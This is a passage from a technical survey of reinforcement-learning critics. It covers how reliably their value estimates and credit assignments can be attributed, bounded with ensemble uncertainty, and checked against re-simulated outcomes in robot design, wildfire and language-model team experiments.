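The same study examined whether the choice matters to people who read the explanations. It compared eight kinds of Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants judged cases from five datasets on risks such as fraud and loan default, and saw the same display for every method.

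Participants found explanations clearest when every absent feature was drawn separately, which ignores all dependencies and so produces the least realistic inputs of the data-based methods. The odds of a "clear" rating were 1.52 times the average for this method and 1.23 times the average for conditional values, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Conditional values raised the odds of greater confidence to 1.58 times those with no explanation, but did not improve accuracy (0.99 times the odds). No method reliably improved accuracy. The models being explained were risk models rather than critics, but the results are a reason not to choose a method because its explanations seem clear or make people feel sure.

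### What unlimited data cannot settle

More data of the same kind can improve estimates of conditional averages, but it cannot show the outcome of an action the agent never takes. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. Such an agent may do badly because of its decision rule or its world model. The paper attributes to the decision rule any loss that would remain if the same rule were used with a perfect world model, and attributes the rest to the world model.

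The proof uses a task with three actions. Action a₀ always fails, a₂ always gives a reward of 10, and a₁ gives the same reward with some unknown probability. The agent's decision rule considers only a₀ and a₁, and breaks ties in favour of a₀. The agent's world model predicts that every action fails, so the agent always takes a₀ and misses the reward of 10 it could have earned.

| Success rate of a₁ | Loss due to decision rule | Loss due to world model | What the agent records |
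|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | a₀, no reward |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | a₀, no reward |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | a₀, no reward |

With a perfect world model, the agent would choose a₁ if a₁ sometimes succeeds, so the success rate determines how the loss divides. But the records are identical in every row, even after infinitely many episodes. Any estimate x of the decision rule's share has an error of |x| in the first row and |x − 10| in the last. These errors add up to at least 10, so one of them is at least 5. No estimate can therefore have a smaller worst-case error than always guessing 5, even with full knowledge of the decision rule and the world model.

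The world model in this example is perfectly accurate for the action the agent takes, so testing it on recorded data would reveal no error. The theorem is about blame for lost return, but its example applies directly to assigning credit to actions. The advantage of a₁ over a₀ is 10 times the unknown success rate, so it could be anything from 0 to 10.

Controlled trials of a₁ answer the question. One trial is not enough, because a single success is compatible with any success rate above zero. If a₁ succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, its estimated success rate is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03, and the decision rule's estimated share of the loss is about 1, with a standard error of 0.3.

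Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of small simulated worlds. The worlds in each pair had the same records and learned model but differed in one untried action. The attribution was correct 50.25% of the time without trials and every time with targeted trials. The researchers built the pairs to be indistinguishable without trials, so the first figure had to be close to 50% and doesn't show how often real tasks are this ambiguous.

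The number of trials needed to compare the actions grows with the inverse square of the difference in their returns, so confirming an advantage of 0.1 takes about a hundred times as many trials as confirming an advantage of 1.

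## Can ensembles and uncertainty estimates show where the critic stops being reliable?

Ensembles and uncertainty estimates can show this only in part. An ensemble is a set of critics trained for the same task, usually on the same data and with the same architecture but from different random initial weights. If the critics disagree strongly about an input, the training data probably doesn't determine its value. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because critics with so much in common can make the same mistake.

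### Why critics agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Training pulls every critic towards the same targets at recorded inputs. At other inputs, a critic's output can still depend on its initial weights. The example with two features that always agree, where the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), shows both effects. Three linear critics w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on it might end up like this:

| Initial weights | Trained weights | Value at (1,1) | Value at (1,0) |
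|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8, −0.6 | 1.2, −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The usual summary of an ensemble is the mean m of its predictions and their spread σ, the standard deviation. At (1,1) the mean is 1 and the spread is 0. At the unseen input (1,0), the mean is 0.63 and the spread is 0.49. The two combine into a lower bound,

m(s, a) − β · σ(s, a),

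where a larger β means more caution. At (1,0) the lower bound is 0.14 for β = 1 and −0.35 for β = 2.

A policy that maximises the lower bound avoids actions the critics disagree about. Suppose an unseen action has a mean of 6 and a spread of 2.5, and a recorded one has a mean of 5 and a spread of 0.1. The unseen action has the higher mean, but with β = 1 the lower bounds are 3.5 and 4.9, so the policy chooses the recorded action.

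An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, used the lowest prediction among N critics instead. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about β standard deviations below the mean, where β is about 0.6 for two critics, just over 1.5 for ten and 3.0 for 500. In a test with ten critics, taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of recorded actions.

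The spread can stay the same when the possible error grows, so it is not an estimate of the error's likely size. Suppose the return at (1,1) were 100 instead of 1. Each critic's value at (1,0) would rise by 49.5, so the spread would still be 0.49, although the true value there could now be 0 or 100. The same holds for infinitely wide networks trained by regression. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a formula for their spread that contains the architecture and the training inputs but not the targets. In this idealised case, the spread measures how loosely the data constrains the network at an input, regardless of the returns.

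### Shared targets can hide the uncertainty

With bootstrapping, a value estimate can be uncertain because of an action several steps later that is missing from the training data. Whether the spread of the ensemble's estimates reflects this uncertainty depends on the targets used to train the critics.

In the column of five squares, the data contains only moves down. Suppose we evaluate a policy that moves down from s1 and s2 but up from s3, and three critics value that unseen move at 0, 1 and 2. If each critic bootstraps from its own estimate, they value (s2, down) at 0, 0.9 and 1.8, a spread (standard deviation) of 0.73. The spread at (s1, down) is 0.66. Both pairs are in the data, but the spread correctly shows that their values depend on guesses about the move up from s3.

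Many methods give all the critics the same cautious target instead. With a lower bound and β = 1, the target for (s2, down) is 0.9 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.17, and all three critics learn it. The lower bound at (s2, down) is the same as before, but the spread is now zero.

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, train critics on a shared target, the lowest prediction minus a multiple of the spread between predictions. At the best setting, this raised the average performance of two online algorithms by 18.5% and 18.8%. Disagreement can therefore help in training, but the disagreement that remains between critics trained on a shared target would give too narrow an error bar.

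Shared targets can also let a penalty meant to lower value estimates raise them instead. Because a network shares weights between inputs, lowering the target for one state-action pair can raise the estimated value of another. If the second value rises by 0.5 whenever the first falls by 1, a penalty of 2 on the first adds 1 to the second. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves that, with shared targets, the supposed lower bound of an infinitely wide network can be higher than the unpenalized estimate. This cannot happen if each critic has its own targets. In a small simulated task with linear critics and shared targets, it happened in 221 of 1,000 runs.

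One method trains up to 64 critics, each on its own targets. In the two largest mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal, it scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL. Versions with shared targets failed completely in the mazes. The best maze results came from subtracting 4 or 8 times the critics' spread (the multiplier β) from their average estimate. This suggests that the spread was much smaller than the critics' real errors, though strong pessimism may help for other reasons too.

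Ensembles also performed poorly when the data was narrow, such as when it came only from an expert. For such data, Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a penalty like CQL's, because critics trained without examples of poor actions have little basis for estimating the value of such actions.

### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

Training with 64 critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one, so researchers have looked for estimates that need less computation. The simplest methods measure how unusual the input is, without using the critic. A density model learns the distribution of the recorded inputs and flags those with low probability. An autoencoder learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them, and flags those it reconstructs badly. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well.

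A critic with the right structure can be accurate far from its training data, so even a perfect density model doesn't show whether the critic is wrong. Rocha and colleagues tested this with a wave-like function whose exact rule could be recovered from the training data. For a model that recovered the rule, the data determined the correct values at 56.3% of the distant test points. Distance-based measures assigned the highest uncertainty to exactly these points, while ensembles of ordinary networks gave wrong predictions for them with low estimated uncertainty.

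Random network distillation measures novelty with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its output on the recorded inputs. The copy is usually good on those inputs and worse elsewhere, so a large squared difference between the two outputs suggests that an input is unfamiliar. For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that half this squared difference, averaged over K outputs, has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. The calculation doesn't use rewards, so it can't show whether a value is too high or too low.

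The proof covers regression on fixed targets. With bootstrapping, novelty at one input misses uncertainty about later actions. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, address this by giving the second network a small reinforcement learning problem to solve. The fixed random network g supplies an artificial reward,

r = g(s, a) − γ g(s', a'),

which makes g the exact value function of the problem. A second network u then learns this value function by bootstrapping from the recorded transitions. If the data covers what the policy does, u can recover g. Otherwise the two can differ even when u matches all its targets.

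In the column, suppose g is 2 and u is 0.5 for the unseen pair (s3, up), so the error there is 1.5. The target for (s2, down) is then g(s2, down) − 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is 1.35 below g(s2, down). This error carries back to (s1, down), where it is 0.9 × 1.35, or about 1.22. Ordinary distillation would give almost no error at (s2, down) and (s1, down) because both pairs are in the data.

| Estimate | What it measures | Does it include uncertainty about later actions? |
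|---|---|---|
| Density or reconstruction error | How unusual the input is | No |
| Random network distillation | How unusual the input is to a network | No |
| Ensemble with separate targets | Disagreement about the value | Yes |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | Error in a random value function | Yes |

In tests where an agent had to reject tasks it could not perform, the method did about as well as large ensembles while using much less computation.

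Ensemble members can also share weights. The version that needs the least computation uses one network with several output layers, called heads, but its members often differ too little. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026) give each member its own pair of vectors for modifying each shared weight matrix. For a 256-by-256 matrix, this adds 512 numbers per member to the 65,536 shared ones. They report state-of-the-art results on a standard offline benchmark. Ghasemipour and colleagues had earlier found a similar design unreliable in the mazes, along with the other weight-sharing ensembles they tried.

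*Perturb and Correct* (2026) describes a way to build an ensemble from a trained critic. The method randomly changes one layer's weights, then adjusts the network to restore its behaviour on a set of familiar inputs. In tests, the altered networks disagreed more as inputs moved away from that set.

### How to put an error bar on an attribution

An ensemble can also show how much an attribution depends on the critic's initial weights:

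1. Train several critics with different initial weights and separate targets.
2. Compute the attribution once with each critic. Use the same samples to fill in absent features each time, so that sampling noise doesn't add to the spread.
3. Report the mean and the spread for each feature or action.

For the three critics in the first table, the interventional Shapley values at (1,1) are (0.35, 0.15), (0, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.1). Their mean and standard deviation are 0.32 ± 0.25 for x₁ and 0.18 ± 0.25 for x₂, a spread too large to show which feature matters more. Yet all three critics predict 1 at (1,1), so the error bar on the predicted value is zero.

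*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses the same calculation to divide a prediction's uncertainty among its features. It computes the covariance matrix of the attributions from all the members and takes the variances on its diagonal. Interpreting these variances as shares of the uncertainty requires an attribution method that is linear in the prediction and whose attributions add up to a fixed total. Even then, the variances need not add up to the variance of the prediction. In the example they are 0.06 each, while the variance of the prediction is zero, because any change in one feature's attribution is cancelled by an opposite change in the other's.

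Each critic in an ensemble can separately calculate the counterfactual credit that Moghaddasi studies, using the same formula. With 20 actions and five critics, this takes 100 values per agent and decision instead of 20. Error bars on the separate action values can't replace this calculation, because they don't show how much the credit varies between critics. Suppose a policy takes two actions equally often, and three critics estimate their values as (10, 8), (12, 10) and (14, 12). Each action's value has a spread of 1.6, but the first action's credit is +1 under all three critics. If the estimates are instead (10, 6), (10, 10) and (10, 14), the first action's value has no spread, but its credits are +2, 0 and −2.

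It is also a mistake to divide the spread by the square root of the number of critics, as one would for the standard error of a mean. With 100 critics, the error bar would shrink to a tenth of the spread, although the extra critics would add no information about the untried action.

Studies outside reinforcement learning show that ensemble members can differ widely in which inputs they treat as important. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across the members of ensembles trained on medical data. On a heart-disease dataset, one member ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors, while some others ranked them at the bottom. Averaging the members gave the most stable predictions in the study, so a stable average can hide large differences in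 explanation. *RoSHAP* (2026) cites earlier evidence that attributions are especially unstable for out-of-distribution inputs.

An error bar of zero doesn't prove that an attribution is right. If all three critics had started with both weights at zero, they would all have attributed 0.25 to each feature, and the error bar would have been zero. Conditional sampling also gives 0.25 ± 0 here, and neither result shows which feature produces the return.

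### A critic that redesigned robots

The best test of these ideas comes from robot design. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a policy and a critic to control simulated walking robots with randomly varied bodies. The critic's input included the robot's design, given as hundreds of numbers such as masses, foot sizes, joint limits and gains (how strongly the motors correct position errors). The researchers froze both networks and changed the design step by step along the critic's gradient to raise the predicted value. They then ran the policy on the new design in the simulator.

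The critic's gradient attributes the predicted value to the design parameters, so the final run tests whether acting on this attribution raises the real return. The main experiments used the four-legged Unitree Go2 with 358 parameters, the two-legged MIT Humanoid with 514 and the six-legged Golem with 688. The critic had three heads on shared lower layers, and the search maximised

(mean predicted value) − λ · ‖f − f_ref‖² / d.

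Here f is the design, with each parameter scaled to lie between −1 and 1, f_ref is a reference design and d is the number of parameters. The penalty creates a soft trust region, an area around the reference where the search relies on the critic. The references were the robots' existing designs, and each search started from a random one. The table shows the average change in return over ten searches:

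| Robot | No penalty | Penalty, λ = 100 | Penalty only, critic ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | −18.93 | +20.60 | +19.60 |
| MIT Humanoid | +2.21 | +28.84 | +27.97 |
| Golem | +0.50 | +16.85 | +16.35 |

Without the penalty, the search exploited the critic's errors. In three searches on the Go2, the average predicted value rose from 2.4 to 6.2 while the return fell from 27.6 to 8.7. With the penalty, the return rose to 41.8 but the predicted value reached only 5.8, so choosing between the two final designs by predicted value would have meant picking the worse one.

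The last column is a control in which the search moves towards the reference design without using the critic. The Go2 gained 19.60 with this control, so using the critic added only 1.00, and it did so at only one positive value of λ. At the seven other positive values tested, the Go2 gained about 14, less than with the control. The humanoid is better evidence for the critic, since every positive value beat the control, by between 0.9 and 3.2.

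Bohlinger and Peters also ran searches that used a random design as both the starting point and the reference, so there was no good design to return to. With λ = 20, the average return over three searches rose from 27.6 to 37.2 on the Go2, from 0.2 to 18.5 on the humanoid and from 2.3 to 7.0 on Golem. The critic's gradient therefore contained useful information about the designs.

### Could disagreement have stopped the search?

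To see where the critic failed, Bohlinger and Peters took the design found with the penalty and multiplied its distance from the reference. They compared the return with the mean prediction and the disagreement among the three heads. Because returns and predicted values are on different scales, the relevant comparison is whether they rise and fall together.

| Robot | Distance | Return | Predicted value | Disagreement |
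|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Humanoid | 0 (reference) | 30.4 | 5.32 | 0.00 |
| | 3 times | 30.6 | 5.48 | 0.02 |
| | 5 times | 4.4 | 5.03 | 0.16 |
| Go2 | 0 (reference) | 41.0 | 5.63 | 0.04 |
| | 3 times | 42.4 | 5.98 | 0.12 |
| | 5 times | 38.6 | 4.52 | 0.61 |
| Golem | 0 (reference) | 19.7 | 4.96 | 0.02 |
| | 3 times | 9.6 | 5.34 | 0.23 |
| | 5 times | 5.0 | 2.20 | 1.26 |
| | 8 times | 0.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

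At five times the distance, the humanoid's return had fallen by 86%, but its predicted value had fallen by only 5%. The ensemble's disagreement was a clearer warning, rising from 0.00 to 0.16. On the Go2, however, a disagreement of 0.12 was harmless, and at 0.61 the robot still achieved over 90% of its best return.

No single threshold works well for both robots. A limit of 0.14 would separate the humanoid's collapse from the Go2's best designs, but nobody could have known that without running the robots. It would also reject the Go2 design at 0.61. Another problem is that Golem's disagreement fell from 1.26 to 0.46 between five and eight times the distance, while its return fell to zero.

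Bohlinger and Peters tried replacing the distance penalty with limits on disagreement between the ensemble's heads, and also tried maximising a lower bound. Neither gave a reliable trust region, because the heads sometimes agreed on catastrophically wrong predictions. An optimiser makes this worse because it searches for designs with high predictions and low disagreement, and these include designs that all the heads wrongly rate highly.

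They also tested random designs and found that predicted values and returns both fell with distance from the reference. They conclude that the critic was too optimistic in particular regions that the search had found, rather than about distant designs in general. This conclusion fits the Go2 better than the humanoid. When three random humanoid designs moved from a quarter to half of their full distance, the average return fell from 27.9 to 13.1, but the predicted value fell only from 5.32 to 5.24.

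The study also checked its attributions by copying individual groups of parameters from the final design into the initial one. For the humanoid, copying only the optimised gains raised the return from 5.8 to 12.5. The complete new design reached 31.1, so the gains alone achieved about a quarter of the improvement. For Golem, copying only the optimised gains made the initial design worse, even though those gains were part of a successful design. Across 17 partly modified designs, the rank correlation between predicted value and return was 0.40 overall and between 0.50 and 0.83 for the individual robots, so the critic was a useful but rough guide to which changes mattered.

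### How a whole ensemble can be wrong

Critics with the same architecture tend to extrapolate the same way. For example, ten ReLU networks trained on y = x² between −3 and 3 would all predict about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Networks that revert to a constant on unfamiliar inputs can also agree, because those trained on the same targets revert to about the same constant.

An and colleagues analysed this problem for actions close to those in the data. Suppose three critics agree on the value of a recorded action. Per unit of steering, their estimates change by −1, 0 and +1, but per unit of braking, all three rise by 2. Changing the steering by 0.5 gives the estimates a standard deviation of 0.41, while changing the braking by 0.5 leaves them in agreement, even if the wheels would lock. On one Hopper dataset, the critics' slopes were so similar that the method needed 500 critics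 to learn stably.

They added a training term that makes the slopes differ, which cut the number of critics needed to about a tenth. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) also trains critics to disagree away from the data. This makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, but the amount of disagreement depends partly on the strength of the training term, so it is harder to interpret as an error bar.

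*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the effect of shared errors for models that score answers, and the same algebra applies to critics. Suppose J critics have errors that average zero, with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two critics. Then

expected disagreement (as a variance) = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

expected squared error of their average = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

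For five critics with σ² = 4 and independent errors, the disagreement is 3.2 and the squared error is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.9, the squared error more than quadruples to 3.68, but the ensemble looks more certain because the disagreement falls by a factor of ten to 0.32. Adding critics can't bring the squared error below σ²ρ, which is 3.6 here. The paper concludes that scores and disagreement can't reveal a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions.

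In tests on trained networks, too, disagreement between ensemble members is most informative near the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) trained five copies of a model that predicts what will happen after an agent acts. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 when the actions were random. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close the input was to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

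Disagreement can also rise when an input is no further from the data. This happened in the language-model experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, where average disagreement among the reward models was 1.80 for the least conservative version and 2.09 for the most conservative.

A threshold on the variance among critics can work when engineers have examples of inputs that should trigger it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose critics sometimes gave high values to impossible actions. For each skill, the researchers generated 100,000 states and actions known to be invalid, without simulation. The variance was about ten times as large on these as on the training data, so the researchers could set a threshold between the two. The thresholds differed by skill, from 0.06 for pushing to 0.12 for placing. An untried but possible action is harder to calibrate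 for, because nobody knows in advance whether the critic's value for it is wrong.

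## How well does a critic's credit match real outcomes where it can be checked?

In the few studies that have checked, a critic's credit matched real outcomes poorly, even when the critic predicted returns well. Re-simulation tests this credit by restoring a saved state, running it again with a different action and recording what happens. This replaces the critic's estimate for the untaken action with a real outcome.

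### Why both runs need the same luck

A re-simulated outcome depends on chance as well as on the action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. The agent's action adds 1 or 0 to the return, and a coin adds 100 if it lands heads, so the return for either action has a standard deviation of 50. If we toss the coin again for each run, the difference between the two actions' returns has a standard deviation of about 71, and we need 500,000 pairs of runs to bring the standard error of the average difference down to 0.1. If both runs use the same toss, the difference is always 1 and one pair is enough.

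The variance of a difference between two returns G and G' is

Var(G − G') = Var(G) + Var(G') − 2 Cov(G, G').

Sharing the random draws increases the covariance between the returns, which reduces the variance of their difference without changing its average.

Moghaddasi built a wildfire simulator, FLARE, that can restore any moment of a fire along with the state of its random number generator. One test simulated a single step with and without an agent's attempt to suppress the fire, using 256 pairs of random draws at each of 32 saved moments. The variance of the measured effect was 934 times larger when the two runs used independent draws than when they shared the same draws. 46.9% of the measurements were negative with independent draws, and none were with shared draws. A negative measurement would mean that fighting the fire helped it burn, which the simulator's rules make impossible.

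### An audit of four critics

FLARE's team has four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. Each of an agent's 20 actions combines a move with a choice of how to suppress the fire, and the team loses reward as the fire burns. Moghaddasi checked the credit from four trained COMA-style critics as follows:

1. Save a moment from an episode and select one agent.
2. Run the episode to its end once for each of the agent's 20 actions, using the same random draws. The teammates' actions stay fixed at the saved moment, and afterwards every agent follows its trained policy.
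3. Repeat this with 16 sets of random draws and average the returns for each action.
4. Subtract the policy-weighted average over the 20 actions to get each action's credit, and compare it with the critic's.

Doing this for eight agents at eight moments gave 1,280 credits per critic. The table shows root-mean-square errors in thousandths of a unit of return. If a critic gave every action zero credit, its error would equal the root-mean-square size of the measured credit.

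| Critic | R² for returns | Error in return | Error in credit | Error of zero credit | Credit error ÷ zero-credit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.954 | 11.7 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 8.8 |
| B | 0.911 | 15.9 | 1.79 | 0.12 | 14.9 |
| C | 0.950 | 11.6 | 1.12 | 0.07 | 15.6 |
| D | 0.935 | 13.4 | 2.09 | 0.17 | 12.2 |

All four critics predicted the team's return well, but the error in their credit was 9 to 16 times what it would have been if every action had been given zero credit.

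The true factor is probably larger, because noise in the replays inflates the measured credit. Seven of the eight moments also came late in the episode, when an action has little time to affect the fire. At eight earlier moments, with 64 replays per action, the critics' error was 20 to 42 times the error from assigning zero credit. For critic D, this ratio rose from 20 with 16 replays to 34 with 256.

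In 19 to 47 of each critic's original 64 cases, none of the agent's 20 actions changed the return in any replay. The critics still assigned credit to these actions. In one such case, critic A's credit reached 0.0061, more than 40 times the typical size of the measured credit.

The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for every agent (the median rank correlation between agents was 0.98 to 0.99), although they received each agent's identity and type. A bulldozer can clear three cells at once where a hand crew clears one, so the best action should often differ. Untrained critics of the same design had the same correlation, so training had not made the rankings specific to each agent. This finding uses only the critics' outputs, so it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the re-simulations.

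An error in size alone might be harmless, because the training algorithm rescales credit within each batch. Credit that was ten times too large for every action would train the same policy. The order of the actions would still matter, but the audit could not determine whether the critics ranked them correctly. The average rank correlation between a critic's credit and the measured credit was between −0.04 and 0.07, but the measurements also barely agreed with each other. When Moghaddasi split the 16 replays into halves, the cosine similarity between the two sets of measured credit ranged from −0.45 to 0.15. Even with 256 replays per action, run for one critic, the measurements did not reach a precision threshold set in advance.

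### Training agents on measured credit

Moghaddasi also compared four training signals, with eight runs each. The burn score is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. The table gives the interquartile mean of the eight runs on 30 new fires.

| Training signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Simulator credit | 20.9% |
| Local reward for suppression at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
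| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Learned credit from a critic | 27.0% |

To calculate simulator credit, the program reruns the current step without the agent's suppression and measures how much more burns. This signal beat each of the others in all eight pairs of runs with matching seeds. It is simpler than the credit in the audit because it counts only what happens within that step, so a fireline that stops the fire ten steps later gets no credit when it is built.

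Learned credit did no better than giving every agent the same reward. In four of its eight runs, the policy had stopped changing because all its action scores had passed a fixed limit. Removing the limit didn't help. The burn score was 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for shared reward in the same round of experiments. Wrong credit is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because learned credit also changes the critic's design and how the training signal is calculated.

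### Why good predictions can give bad credit

Moghaddasi proved that recorded returns alone don't determine the value of an untaken action, so missing coverage is one cause of the error. But the audit weights each error by the probability that the policy takes the action, so rarely taken actions add little to the totals in the table. Missing coverage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole error.

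Another cause is that credit is a small difference between large values. For critic A, the measured credit was about 0.00014, while the error in the return was 0.0117. Most of that error is common to all 20 actions and cancels in the subtraction, but the remaining error of 0.00126 is still about nine times the credit.

An error of this size barely changes R². Critic A's R² implies that the returns had a standard deviation of about 0.055, so the agent's credit accounts for roughly seven millionths of their variance. A critic that ignored the agent's action could have had the same R² to three decimal places.

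Credit can be wrong even well inside the training distribution. Suppose two actions have expected returns that differ by 0.0001, and chance gives each action's return a standard deviation of 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.0001 takes 20,000 records of each action in that situation. A critic can pool records from similar situations, but this helps only if the difference between the actions is similar there too.

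Moghaddasi tested the coverage explanation by training critics on outcomes of untaken actions. At each update, the simulator re-ran 128 randomly chosen decisions for one step, each with 4 of the 19 untaken actions. The critic's target for an untaken action b was

y_b = G + (r_b − r_a) + γ(v_b − v_a),

where G is the usual target for the action taken, a. The rewards r_a and r_b are those of the re-simulated step, and v_a and v_b are the critic's values for the states that follow.

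The burn score was 26.9%, slightly better than the 27.3% without these targets but worse than shared reward in all eight pairs. In a smaller trial with three runs, the critic also had a separate output layer for each type of agent. It learned to rank actions differently for different agents, and the rank correlation between agents fell from about 0.98 to between 0.14 and 0.30. This didn't help the agents fight the fire, as the burn score was still 26.9%.

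Coverage could still be a cause. Only the first step of each target is a real outcome, and v_b is the critic's own estimate for a state the agent didn't visit. The benefit of a move towards the fire may come many steps later, and that part of the target still depends on the critic's estimate. Training on longer re-simulations hasn't been tested.

### Real continuations in language-model teams

Teams of language models can be easier to re-simulate than a fire, because restoring the text restores the situation if the agents communicate only through text and the log contains everything they read. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3. C3 returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes an alternative and lets the later agents finish the task. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives.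 If four alternatives succeed in 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of their continuations, the first has a credit of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

One experiment compared C3 with a critic on a team of two language models, where one plans the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carries it out. The critic was a pretrained text encoder, trained to predict a plan's success rate. Its training data covered 400 decision points, each with four alternative plans and four real continuations per plan. The test used 100 new decision points, with 16 fresh continuations per plan as the reference.

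| Estimate of credit | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Trained critic | 0.29 |
| C3, four continuations per plan | 0.69 |
| Another 16 continuations per plan | 0.73 |

With four continuations, C3 agreed with the reference almost as closely as two independent references agreed with each other. The critic still did worse than C3 when trained on two or four times as much data. The upper end of the critic's 95% confidence interval never exceeded 0.45, while the lower end of C3's was 0.59.

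C3 had one advantage in this comparison, since it ran 16 continuations at each test point (four for each plan) and the critic ran none. But a lack of alternatives in the training data is a less likely explanation for this critic's errors than for those in FLARE. This critic was trained on real outcomes for four plans at every training point, and the same language model wrote the plans in the test. Its errors are further evidence that credit can be wrong within the training distribution, although a larger critic might do better.

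C3 also improved training. With messages limited to 512 tokens, the team solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 69.3% when a critic supplied the credit and 74.5% when every message in a run received the same score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the advantage over the critic shrank to 0.6 percentage points (89.5% against 88.9%). C3 used 37% fewer training tokens in that setting because it regenerates only the messages after the one it evaluates.

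Real continuations become less informative when a message has little influence on the result. Chen and colleagues split the four continuations of each alternative message from the first agent into two halves and compared the rankings from each half. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for the team of two, 0.15 for a chain of five agents and 0.01 for a chain of ten. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, so its alternative messages hardly differ in value. By the formula they use to explain these results, each half would need about 110 continuations per message, instead of two, to rank those messages as reliably as in the team of two.

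Deleting a message takes less compute than sampling alternatives, but it measures the value of having the agent there at all, not the value of the message the agent wrote, and more runs cannot correct this. Chen and colleagues prove that if later agents normally read the message, deleting it gives them inputs that the intact team would not produce. Real outcomes can therefore be the wrong reference if the tested change creates such inputs.

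### Dividing an episode's return among its actions

Li and colleagues use re-simulation to calculate a Shapley value for every action in an episode, treating the actions as the players. To evaluate a set of actions, the simulator replaces them with new ones from a baseline policy and subtracts the new return from the original. As long as the re-run matches the original in state and action, it reuses the original outcomes. Once they differ, it draws new random events, so the two runs no longer share all their randomness.

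In one test, the first action leads to either a skill branch, where the last action determines the reward, or a luck branch, where a coin toss does. The Shapley method correctly gives the last action zero credit on the luck branch, even when the agent wins. Several rival methods learned this task as well or better when the rewards had no added noise, but the Shapley method did best when the noise had a standard deviation of 3.

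In another task, the agent had to make a series of correct choices while resisting smaller immediate rewards. Only the Shapley method, combined with replay of important past episodes, worked for chains longer than ten steps. But it used 16 re-simulations per episode, and it was not the best method when Li and colleagues counted all simulated steps. These are small artificial tasks with known causes, so they don't show how the method would perform in something like FLARE.

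A critic can shorten each re-simulation by estimating the later rewards, but this brings its errors back. If the critic's largest error is ε, the bias in an action's credit is at most

2γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) × ε,

where λ = 1 means using real rewards to the end and λ = 0 means using only one real reward before the critic's estimate. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.98ε for λ = 0, 1.66ε for λ = 0.95 and zero for λ = 1. Even mostly real rewards leave a weak guarantee. In the FLARE audit the critics' typical error in the return was about 80 to 160 times the measured credit, so a bound of this kind would say almost nothing about it.

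Exact credit also depends on the baseline an action is compared with. Li and colleagues show this with a 13-step path on which an agent collects a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Nearly every step receives similar credit when the baseline is random behaviour, but the steps after the door receive almost none when the baseline is a policy that heads straight for the goal, because that policy would have taken them anyway. A fair test of a critic must therefore use the critic's own baseline, as the FLARE audit does.

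### When a wrong critic still gives the right gradient

Training can succeed with badly wrong credit. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions with returns of 10 and 8, and its one parameter is the log-odds of the first action. The policy gradient multiplies the return minus a baseline B by +½ for the first action and −½ for the second. The average update is

½ × ½ (10 − B) − ½ × ½ (8 − B) = 0.5

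for any B. With the correct baseline of 9, the credits are +1 and −1. With a baseline of 15 they are −5 and −7, which makes both actions look harmful, but the average update is still 0.5. The cost is noise: individual updates are −2.5 and +3.5 instead of 0.5 each time.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that this holds for any critic used as a baseline, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own output, which is also the condition in Huang's proof for SAFE. They also prove that the critic's error passes unchanged into the attribution.

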